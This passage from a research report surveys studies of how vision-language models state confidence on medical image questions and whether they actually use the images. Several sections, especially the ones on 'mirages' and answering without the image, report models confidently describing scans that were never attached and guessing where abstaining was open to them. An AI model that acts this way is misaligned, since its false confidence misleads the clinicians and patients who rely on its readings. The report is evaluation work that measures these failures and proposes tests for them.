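It barely improved confidence calibration. ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.38, but average confidence on wrong answers rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Abstention on non-brain images fell from 74% to 50%, and MedGemma accepted many of those images as brain scans. The one clear gain was in the open-ended version of the questions, where the rate of invented findings on images that did not support them fell from 13% to 6%.

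The audit also credits medical training with better tumour detection, because balanced accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.58. The separate rates in the November study show that this rise came from fewer false alarms. MedGemma correctly answered "no" on 73% of healthy volunteers' slices, compared with 27% for its base model, Gemma-3-4B. But it found only 42% of the slices with a lesion, while the base model found 62%. Anyone choosing between the two to avoid missing tumours would have been better off with Gemma-3-4B, though with many more false alarms.

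This result may not hold for other medical models, because it comes from a single pair of models and the training changed both how images enter the model and what it learned about medicine.

### Trying every threshold

For the November study, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues added two reasoning models, GLM-4.6V-Flash with 9 billion parameters and Qwen3.6-27B. They dropped the controls, the slices with missing masks, and the slices with non-empty masks covering fewer than 25 points. That left 3,888 slices: 840 with a lesion and 366 without one from the glioma patients, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. They asked all eight models whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality.

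None of the eight models answered well. The best balanced accuracy on the patients' slices was 0.66, and all eight agreed with the mask on fewer than 1% of the slices with a lesion. Yet every model's average confidence was between 0.67 and 0.96 in every group.

The test favored the filter because the researchers chose each model's threshold after seeing which answers were right. They tried every confidence value the model had used and kept the one with the highest coverage within the error budget. Someone choosing a threshold in advance could do no better on the same slices.

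At an error budget of 5%, no confidence threshold worked for any model on the glioma patients, even when chosen in hindsight. The hospital in the earlier example, which needed a 95% chance of being right before skipping a referral, would have had to refer every slice. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the slices, or about 294 of 1,206, and every other model kept at most 2.5%. At 20%, two models kept around half.

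| Model | Lesion slices found | "No" right, patients | "No" right, healthy volunteers | Coverage at 20% error, best threshold | Coverage at 20% error, best rule without confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42% | 62% | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20% | 87% | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 98% | 84% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 47% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 81% | 73% | 0 | 35.2% |
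| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 70% | 53% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 57% | 63% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 60% | 69% | 57.8% | 0 |

Picking the threshold in hindsight gives the best result the filter could achieve, so the zeros at 5% are strong evidence that it fails on these slices. For the same reason, the 24.4% at 10% is optimistic until someone checks the threshold on other patients. The study also gives no uncertainty interval for that figure.

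At the 20% budget, the answers accepted from Gemma-4-12B must also have been almost entirely "yes," because every error among them was a false alarm, while more than half of the model's "no" answers on patients were wrong. The filter could therefore confirm lesions in people already known to have had a glioma but could not rule them out, so a radiologist would still have to read every slice the model labeled normal.

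### Confidence in the answer or in the case

The filter may do so badly because a model's stated confidence can depend on which answer it gives rather than on the image. Suppose a model always states 0.97 with "yes" and 0.90 with "no", whatever the slice looks like. If its "yes" answers are right more often than its "no" answers, its confidence will correlate with correctness, although it carries no information beyond the answer itself. Covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, can separate this effect from any real ability to tell a correct "yes" from a wrong one.

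As before, c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let q be the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ the average confidence on "yes" and on "no", and a₁ and a₀ the share of each that is right. Writing E for an average, the covariance over all slices is

Cov(c, z) = E[cz] − E[c] · E[z]

Among the "yes" answers alone, the average of cz equals μ₁a₁ plus the covariance within that group, Cov₁. The same holds for "no" with μ₀a₀ and Cov₀. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

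E[cz] = q(μ₁a₁ + Cov₁) + (1 − q)(μ₀a₀ + Cov₀)

E[c] · E[z] = (qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀) · (qa₁ + (1 − q)a₀)

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms leaves

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(a₁ − a₀) + q · Cov₁ + (1 − q) · Cov₀

The first product, the answer term, is positive when the answer a model states more confidently is also the one that is right more often in this group of people. The other two, the within-answer terms, are positive when right answers get higher confidence than wrong answers of the same kind ("yes" or "no"). A confidence filter needs the within-answer terms to do more than sort "yes" from "no".

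The published rates for Gemma-4-12B are enough to work out how much its stated confidence depended on which answer it gave. Its confidence averaged 0.969 on correct "yes" answers, 0.970 on wrong "yes" answers, and 0.905 on "no" answers, whether right or wrong. On average, it was about 0.065 higher for "yes" than for "no".

| Gemma-4-12B | Glioma patients | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers, q | 0.519 | 0.475 |
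| "Yes" answers that are right, a₁ | 0.826 | 0 |
| "No" answers that are right, a₀ | 0.443 | 1 |
| μ₁ − μ₀ | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Answer term | +0.006 | −0.016 |

For the patients, the calculation is 0.519 × 0.481 × 0.065 × (0.826 − 0.443), or about +0.006. For the volunteers, it is 0.475 × 0.525 × 0.065 × (0 − 1), or about −0.016. The model's confidence is the same in both columns. The sign changes because "yes" is usually right for the patients and always wrong for the volunteers.

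In healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right. Correctness therefore cannot vary within an answer, so both within-answer terms are zero and the answer term accounts for the whole covariance between confidence and correctness. The measured correlation was −0.82 in this group, meaning that higher confidence went with wrong answers, and positive in the patients. All eight models showed a reversal of this kind between the two groups, though the correlations for MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were close to zero.

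The patients' within-answer part is harder to estimate. Because each answer is either right or wrong, Cov₁ equals a₁(1 − a₁) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong "yes" answers. The published averages differ by 0.001, which would make the term negligible, but they pool patients with healthy volunteers. This makes the whole calculation approximate and affects this term most. By the rates in the table, about 1,270 of Gemma-4-12B's roughly 1,380 false alarms came from healthy volunteers. The average of 0.970 therefore mainly reflects the volunteers, and confidence on the patients' false alarms could be lower. If it were 0.95, the within-answer part would be about +0.001, still well below the answer term.

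Some such signal must exist, because Gemma-4-12B kept a quarter of the slices at 10% error, while 17% of its "yes" answers overall were wrong. The averages can differ only slightly even when the answers at the top of the scale form a useful group. The covariance explains why confidence appears to track correctness in one population and not in another, but only the threshold search shows how many answers a filter can keep.

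The pattern fits Kumaran's result on text questions, where stated confidence tracked how firmly a model committed to its answer more than whether the answer was correct. A model that commits more firmly to "tumour" than to "no tumour" will state higher confidence when it answers "tumour", whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Why healthy volunteers make a bad test

A hospital that wanted to check a model cheaply might start with scans of healthy people, because the right answer is always "no". The error rate on such scans is the share of "yes" answers, so a program that always answered "no" would make no errors. InternVL2.5-8B answered "yes" on 4% of the healthy volunteers' slices, so it met a 5% error budget without referring any. But it missed 58% of the patients' slices that had a lesion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% budget on the volunteers, also without referring any slices, but missed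 96% of the lesions in patients.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest ECE of the six models in the audit. Its milder confidence makes its calibration look better, but it almost never found anything on the one question with clear medical consequences.

Testing only on patients does not show how often a model's "yes" answers would be wrong in other settings, because the share of scans with a lesion differs between a cancer clinic and a general ward. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated the effect by reweighting the patients' slices while holding each model's hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed. About 70% of the original slices had a lesion, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% had one, then in a batch of 1,000 slices the model would find about 62 of the 100 with lesions and raise false alarms on about 268 of the other 900. About 81% of its "yes" answers would then be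 wrong, at the same stated confidence.

For the four models with the necessary data, the answer term changes sign when about half the slices have a lesion. Below that share, the answer Gemma-4-12B states more confidently is the less reliable one. This is a calculation, not a trial of one threshold in two clinics, and real clinics would also differ in other ways. Gemma-4-12B's false-alarm rate was 47% in healthy volunteers, compared with 30% on patients' slices without a lesion.

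### Accepting every "tumour" answer

If most of the useful information lies in the answer, a hospital could ignore confidence and accept every reading that gives a particular answer. The rule in the last column of the table above uses the best of accepting every "yes", every "no", or everything. At a 20% budget on the patients, it beat the best confidence threshold for two models.

For MedGemma-4B, about 16% of "yes" answers were wrong, so accepting all of them covered 35.2% of slices within the budget, which no confidence threshold could do. The model seems to have stated "no" a little more confidently than "yes", and 62% of its "no" answers were wrong, so a threshold accepted its least accurate answers first. For Gemma-4-12B, the answer stated more confidently was also the more accurate one, and the rule gained less, covering 51.9% of slices against 48.3% with a threshold. Some of its "yes"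 answers had the same confidence values as "no" answers, so a threshold low enough to include them also admitted those "no" answers.

Qwen3.6-27B's result, 57.8% for the threshold and nothing for the rule, is only weak evidence of the opposite. Its "yes" answers made up 59.8% of slices and were 20.2% wrong, so they narrowly missed the budget, and dropping a few of them was enough to meet it. Gemma-4-12B's result at the 10% budget is better evidence that confidence can add something. No model's "yes" answers were less than 14% wrong, so no rule that accepted all of them could have met that budget.

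The rule works in these patients because most of their slices contain a lesion, and it would fail badly on healthy people. It is best used as a baseline. If a confidence filter cannot beat it, there is no evidence that the filter detects the model's errors.

### Small lesions get no extra caution

Lesion size is another test of whether confidence follows difficulty. The eight models found between 3% and 46% of the smallest lesions, which covered 0.25 to 1 square centimetre on the slice, and most did much better on larger ones. Qwen3.6-27B nearly doubled its hit rate from the smallest group to the largest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence rose from 0.93 to 0.95.

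The small rises in average confidence may have little to do with better judgement. A model answers "yes" more often as lesions get larger. If it states higher confidence for "yes" than for "no", its average will rise even if its confidence in each answer stays the same. A doctor relying on the stated confidence would get almost no warning on the slices where the model was most likely to miss something.

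### How much the labels can bear

The tumour question depends on masks that other people drew for another purpose. Correia de Verdier, Saluja and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* that, to make the masks, five neural networks outlined each lesion and an algorithm merged the outlines. Annotators then corrected the result by hand, and a board-certified neuroradiologist approved it. The annotators had four MRI sequences and an extra image that highlighted subtle uptake of the contrast dye.

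The annotation was careful, but it does not quite match the question the models were asked. All the patients had already been treated, and the masks include surgical cavities and changes caused by radiation. The November study counted any of these as a positive. The annotators also left out white-matter patches that clearly came from small-vessel disease, so a model that reported such patches as abnormal would be marked wrong. Conversely, a region outlined using four sequences may be invisible on the one the model received, as the first section noted. No expert read the volunteers' slices individually.

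Label errors matter most at the strictest error budget. If more than 5% of the labels in an accepted set are wrong, even a perfect reader will fail a 5% error budget. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues therefore repeated the search on clearer cases for four models: Gemma-4-12B, MedGemma-4B and the two reasoning models. These cases were lesions of at least 4 square centimetres, on the sequences that show them best, and lesion-free slices at least a centimetre from any outlined tissue. Again, none of the models could keep a single slice within the 5% budget.

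Coverage was less stable at the looser budgets. At 20%, GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage rose from 2.5% to 56% because its "yes" answers moved from just outside the budget to just inside it. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B's coverage rose from 24% to 31%. Doubtful labels may therefore explain some of the low coverage at 10% and 20%. They are less likely to explain the complete failure at 5%, though only a radiologist's reading of the same slices could rule them out.

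The comparison between patients and volunteers is flawed too, because a model could tell the two collections apart without looking at the brain. The BraTS organisers had removed the skull from their images with software, while the IXI slices still showed skull, scalp and sometimes the eyes. The reweighting within the patients' slices avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence that the mix of cases matters.

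### Whole scans and larger models

A single slice is a hard test, and more images help. *OmniBrainBench* (2025), which tested models on questions about brain images, found that accuracy generally rose with the number of images and peaked at four. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, gave GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B every slice of whole brain examinations. Asked neutrally about 320 examinations that radiologists had reported as normal, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a significant abnormality 88% of the time. This fell to 64% when the question assumed an abnormality, and to 51% when it also named a location. Neuro-VL, a specialist model that they trained on nearly a million brain examinations, stayed at 95% or above throughout.

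Those results don't directly measure stated confidence, but they raise a problem for any filter. The November study used neutral wording, and a doctor who asks "where is the tumour?" may get far more false alarms than the test of the threshold allowed for. Adding context about the patient doesn't solve this if the context includes a wrong guess. GPT-5.4 recognised the true type of lesion in 99.6% of cases when the question supplied the correct diagnosis, but in only 45% when it supplied an incorrect one.

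*NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of stated confidence in larger models. In it, 20 models sorted single MRI and CT slices into tumour, stroke, multiple sclerosis, other abnormality or normal. In the final round, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.19 for GPT-5 Chat and 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.35 for MedGemma-4B and 0.32 for its successor, MedGemma 1.5 4B. The three large commercial models were better calibrated, but their confidence still differed from their accuracy by 14 to 23 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not get past the first round, had an ECE of 0.32.

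The nine finalists abstained on fewer than 0.2% of slices. Showing them 20 labelled examples first had mixed effects on calibration: ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose from 0.19 to 0.22 for GPT-5 Chat. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues did not search for acceptance thresholds, and a lower ECE does not guarantee a better filter, so it is unclear whether the commercial models would pass the test that the small ones failed.

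Newer models read images better. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could spot when two brain MRI scans were misaligned. Without any examples, GPT-6 Astra got 91% right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 76%, while MedGemma 1.5 4B got the 50% expected from guessing. These gaps are wide enough that the error rates of the small models in the two Atlanta studies are a poor guide to how the best models would do now.

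It is less clear whether the newer models' confidence has improved as much, and the evidence comes from outside brain imaging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that on four-option text questions, Claude Opus 4.6's stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's had little relation to its accuracy. On photographs of skin conditions, *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave nearly the same confidence to every case. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave its top rating of five out of five, it agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time. Its confidence correlated with theirs at only 0.08, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's at 0.18. The flat confidence that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found is therefore not confined to small open-weight models.

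Filtering by confidence can also work on brain MRI when a model has been trained for the task and the confidence comes from its output probabilities. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a version of the medical model LLaVA-Med trained on 5,000 labelled images. It made 34 errors on 1,000 test images. Withholding the 18 answers with low or widely spread probabilities, 12 of which were wrong, cut the error rate from 3.4% to 2.2%. However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images and may include the same patients, and Alshamlan could report only one pair of cut-offs, with no record of the data used to choose them. The model would also have met a 5% error budget on these test images without the filter.

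## Medical image questions answered without using the image

A confidence filter relies on the model's confidence being about the scan. But a model can answer "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" from the words alone, by giving the answer that usually goes with them, and still be right fairly often. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept each question the same and changed the X-ray to tell such answers from real readings.

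The main test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. For 1,400 of them, the right answer was "yes" about half the time. Another 452 came with a box that a radiologist had drawn around the evidence, and the finding was present in every one. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report matched the X-ray.

The researchers tested eight open-weight systems. Five were vision-language models: three general-purpose (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B) and two medical (MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). Two language models, MedGemma-27B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question. The eighth system, RAD-DINO, is specialist software that received only the X-ray and was used with a small classifier for each finding.

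### Swapping the X-ray

For each question about a finding that a system had answered correctly, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. They did this twice, once with an X-ray for which the same answer was right and once with an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right. A system that reads the image well should keep its answer the first time and change it the second. Their score is the difference:

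swap score = share of answers changed (opposite answer right) − share changed (same answer right)

A perfect reader scores 100 percentage points. A system that always says "yes" never changes its answer, so it scores zero. Tossing a coin also scores zero on average, because half the answers change in both cases.

A system "uses the image" if its score is above zero by more than chance would explain. It "ignores the image" if neither swap changes any correct answer, and it is "unstable" otherwise.

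| System | Changed, same answer right | Changed, opposite answer right | Swap score | Accuracy, all questions | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (X-ray only) | 18% | 60% | 42 | 72% (findings only) | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% | 31 | 69% | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% | 30 | 58% | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% | 23 | 65% | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% | 1 | 47% | Unstable |
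| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 48% | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B (question only) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 55% | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 41% | Ignores image |

Every system fell into the same category on 1,380 questions from a second collection, CheXpert. Mistral's result may not hold for the full model, because the researchers ran a compressed version without its optional reasoning mode.

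Even the systems that use the image repeated about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. Some of these repeated answers were probably misreadings of the new X-ray. Across all questions about findings, including those first answered wrongly, these systems were right on 60% to 69% of the opposite-answer X-rays. They were right only about half the time on the questions they had first answered correctly, which suggests that the name of the finding had helped with some of those first answers.

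MedGemma-27B scored higher than two of the VLMs without receiving any images. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 92%, higher than even Gemma-4-26B, because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. On the 1,976 questions whose right answer depends on the X-ray, its balanced accuracy was 53%, compared with 63% for Gemma-4-26B.

### Hiding the evidence

For a more specific test, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the boxed region. They called a correct "yes" grounded if the answer then changed and ungrounded if it stayed the same. They measured confidence as the probability the system assigned to its chosen answer.

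| System | Confidence, grounded correct | Confidence, ungrounded correct | Confidence, wrong answers (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% | 94.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% | 87.1% |
| RAD-DINO | 68.7% | 91.2% | 80.7% |

All four systems were less confident in answers grounded in the image, so raising the confidence required to accept an answer would tend to discard those answers first. Qwen3-VL-32B and RAD-DINO were less confident in their correct, grounded answers than in their wrong answers.

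Part of this may follow from the definition of a grounded answer. An answer with a probability just above 50% can flip after a slight change to the picture, so the grounded group will tend to contain the less confident answers. An ungrounded answer may also rest on evidence outside the box. Two radiologists rated 120 of the boxes, and one judged only 58 accurate and the other only 47. When two radiologists read X-rays with the box hidden, one changed 38% of his or her correct answers and the other 13%. On the same X-rays, the three VLMs that use the image changed 21% to 28% of their correct answers.

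The table therefore gives no reason to think that high confidence indicates that an answer is based on the boxed evidence, but it does not show that the most confident answers ignore the X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and they did not measure stated confidence, which may give different results.

### Comparison with radiologists

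Two board-certified radiologists read 200 of the X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored 50% to 73%. The radiologists saw the images at more than twice the resolution in each direction, which may explain some of the gap. The four systems that use the image did worst on X-rays without the finding, where they wrongly reported it 40% to 49% of the time.

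A third radiologist joined them for another 80 X-rays, all with the finding present, and the three scored 81%, 74% and 59%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it always answers "yes", so a higher score than radiologists on a test with no negative cases is weak evidence that a model reads X-rays better than they do.

### Removing images and changing answer options

Larger commercial models also do better without images than they should. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The 2025 version gives these results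 for GPT-5:

| What the researchers changed | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the image | NEJM | 81% | 68% |
| Removed the image | *JAMA* | 87% | 83% |
| Removed the image | 175 NEJM questions that need it | 66% | 38% |
| Reordered the options, no image | Same 175 | 38% | 32% |
| Reordered the options, with image | Same 175 | 66% | 71% |
| Replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, no image | Same 175 | 38% | 20% |
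| Replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, with image | Same 175 | 66% | 91% |
| Swapped the image for one that fits a wrong option | 40 NEJM questions | 83% | 52% |

Clinicians had agreed that the 175 questions could not be answered without the image. Without it, GPT-5 still got 38% right, compared with 20% for guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same as GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

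GPT-5 seems to have got much of the missing information from the answer options. Without the image, its accuracy fell to chance when all the wrong options were replaced with ones irrelevant to the question. It could have memorised the published questions, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together as options. With the image, irrelevant options made the questions easier, as they would for a person.

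Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which let the models abstain. Accuracy rose by about 5 to 8 points. The researchers infer that the models eliminated "Unknown" as a weak option instead of using it to express doubt.

The image swap is harder to interpret. It made a previously wrong option correct, so a model that ignored the new image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero on the questions it had originally answered correctly. GPT-5 scored 52%, so the image did affect many of its answers. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to shallow associations between images and diagnoses, but they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

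### Descriptions of images that nobody attached

Questions about a missing image should be the easiest for a model to decline. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, more than 60% of the models' answers were "mirages", meaning they described the missing image without expressing doubt. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of the models.

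Gemini 3 Pro reported an acute stroke on the left side when asked about a nonexistent brain MRI. In a further test, researchers asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, without providing any images. It named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. However, the prompt in this test said that one image was attached, which invited the mistake.

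Mirages were also rarer in the companies' own chat apps, at least when the prompt didn't mention an attachment. The high rates therefore matter most for software that sends scans to a model automatically, where an upload can fail while the question still goes through.

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six benchmarks, including one of microscope images. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. These figures overstate the problem, because guessing also gets some answers right. A model that answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly with images, and guesses at random without them, would still get about 50% right, which is 67% of its original accuracy.

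They also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, but their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, do not fit this. The model answered 758 of 2,000 questions correctly without images (38%) and 78% with them, a gain of 40 points.

The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. The benchmark's wording evidently gives away many answers, though this does not prove that the other models had learned the same clues.

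### Good calibration for the wrong reason

A model's confidence can match its accuracy on a benchmark even if that confidence has nothing to do with the images. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, every answer LLaVA-Med-7B gave was "yes", with an average confidence of 99%. All of these answers were right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01, close to perfect. On the full question set, where just over half the right answers are "no", its ECE was 0.51.

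MedGemma-27B is a less extreme example. On the same 452 questions, its average confidence must have been between 89% and 93%, close to its accuracy of 92%. On the 1,400 more balanced questions, its accuracy was 46%. Of these questions, 800 had exactly the same wording as questions in the first set. Without an image, the model could not tell them apart, so its confidence on them could not fall.

The same would happen if a hospital bought a new portable X-ray machine that produced noisier pictures. Answers based on the pictures would become less accurate, but any confidence that came from the wording of the doctors' questions would stay the same, because the questions would not change. Recalibrating on the old benchmark would not help, because it would set the confidence for each wording from past accuracy.

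Pooling different questions can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Without an image, MedGemma-27B's probability of "yes" separated "yes" cases from "no" cases with an AUROC of 0.59 across all the questions it answered, but exactly 0.50 among X-rays with the same question. Testers should therefore compare confidence between images that share a question.

### When the text is legitimate evidence

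Using the text is reasonable. Radiologists read the patient's history as well as the scan, and a cough and fever make pneumonia more likely whatever the X-ray shows. GPT-5 lost only four points on the *JAMA* questions when the images were removed, and some of the case descriptions may contain enough information for a confident diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

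When a model answers without using the image, a doctor may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 70% based on the symptoms, and a model also gives 70% based on the symptoms, without using the X-ray. If the doctor treats the model's answer as independent evidence from the X-ray, the odds rise from 7:3 to 49:9, or about 84%, even though there is no new evidence.

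Another objection is that the tested models are out of date. The models Gu and colleagues tested and those Asadi and colleagues name date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest in the chest X-ray study came out in April 2026. Some newer models clearly do use images. GPT-6 Astra scored 91% at spotting misaligned brain scans, where guessing gives 50%, and it could hardly have done that from the wording alone.

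A model that reads images better may still fail to notice that one is missing. GPT-5 guessed where the older GPT-4o refused to answer, and Asadi and colleagues found that the latest version of a model could have a higher mirage rate than older ones.

Training may help. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that stopped models from answering questions about blank images. The models still sometimes answered when given an image of the right kind that was not the one the question was about, and they declined to answer about some valid images.

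### Three images for each question

A tester can check for these problems with any labelled set of images and no access to the model's weights. The tester asks each question three times, in separate conversations, with the wording and answer options unchanged:

1. with the true image;
2. with a blank image;
3. with a mismatched image, meaning another patient's scan of the same kind for which a different answer is right.

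The tester records the answer and the confidence each time. For a question whose right answer is "yes", the results might look like this:

| True image | Blank image | Mismatched image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, 95% | Abstains | No, 90% | The answer depends on the image |
| Yes, 95% | Yes, 95% | Yes, 95% | The answer comes from the wording |
| Yes, 95% | No, 95% | No, 90% | The image matters, but the model does not notice when it has nothing to read |
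| Yes, 95% | Abstains | Yes, 95% | The model notices a missing image, but misreads the new one or relies on the wording |

Testing a model only with a blank image can mislead. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed random noise or a photograph of a cat to the VLMs that use the image, the models said "no" to every question about a finding that they answered, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no". The same problem affects comparisons between models. Lotfinia and colleagues report that in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on Italian medical questions fell by about 28% when a blank placeholder replaced the image, while the accuracy of three other models each fell by less than 9%. Some of that difference may reflect what each model does by default when the image is blank.

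A single question is weak evidence that a model ignored the image, because a model that misread the mismatched image would give the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats its comparison of answers with and without the image as only an indirect sign of what the model did. With 100 questions, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Also testing each question with another patient's scan that has the same correct answer shows how often the model changes its answer for no good reason.

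Testers also need to compare the model's confidence with and without the image. If the model answered "yes" with the true image, the tester records the probability it gives "yes" with the blank image. If these blank-image probabilities predict which original answers were right as well as the original confidence does, the confidence's apparent ability to predict correct answers comes from the wording of the questions. Testers can use the same image replacements on a trained confidence probe.

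The tester should not tell the model that an image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked it to guess, it scored lower in most categories, so a warning can hide how much a model normally gets from the text. The test should also run through the software the hospital will use, since chat apps and automated connections gave different mirage rates.

A model should abstain when the image is blank, but not necessarily when it is mismatched. If the question includes no details about the patient, the model cannot detect that the chest X-ray belongs to someone else, and it should read the image as usual. If the text describes an elderly man and the X-ray shows a child, the model should point out the conflict.

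A model can pass all three checks and still rely on the wrong part of the image. It might recognise a collapsed lung by the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat it, and miss the collapse in an untreated patient. Blacking out the region a radiologist has marked can expose some of these shortcuts, if the marks are accurate.

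## Correcting a model's confidence on medical image questions

A hospital can try to correct a model's overconfidence without replacing the model. It can change the prompt, recalibrate the confidence values with labelled examples, retrain the model to state better values, or ask each question several times and count how often the answers agree. Researchers tested all of these methods in 2026. Several brought confidence much closer to accuracy, but fewer improved how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, which determines how many answers a doctor can safely leave unchecked.

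### Changing the prompt

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight generalist models on visual question answering (VQA), using 2,012 questions about medical images. The models came from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families and had 2 to 38 billion parameters. A third of the questions were yes-or-no questions, and the rest were open-ended.

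The researchers first measured confidence by asking each question 20 times and taking the share of answers that matched the most common one. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Model size made little difference to overconfidence. Qwen3-VL-32B got 65% right with an average confidence of 95%, compared with 61% and 94% for the version with 8 billion parameters. InternVL3-38B was less accurate than its 8-billion-parameter version and slightly more overconfident.

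They then tried six ways of asking the models to state their confidence. The table shows averages for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the last row shows agreement among the 20 answers.

| How the model expresses confidence | ECE, yes/no | ECE, open | AUROC, yes/no | AUROC, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A percentage with the answer | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| A percentage after step-by-step reasoning | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
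| A percentage, with a warning that confident errors bring punishment | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Three guesses, each with a probability | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| A percentage in reply to a separate question | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| A phrase such as "highly likely" | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

No prompt wording reliably improved calibration. Asking for three guesses lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on open questions, but nearly all of that drop came from InternVL3-8B, whose ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.14. The same prompt made Qwen3-VL-8B's calibration worse. Threatening punishment did not help.

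The ECE of 0.80 for the separate question probably reflects a flaw in the test. An ECE that high means very few answers were graded correct. This was the only prompt that set no answer format, so the small language model that graded open answers may have rejected long ones. It was strict in general: in a check that concentrated on disputed cases, it rejected 19 of the 77 answers a human expert accepted. True accuracy on open questions was therefore probably a few points higher than the study reports, which is far too little to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points.

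Byun and colleagues did not test commercial models, so better prompts might still work on those.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, a recalibration method from 1999, passes each confidence value c through an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(a·c + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The user fits a and d on labelled examples. With zᵢ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best values are those that minimise

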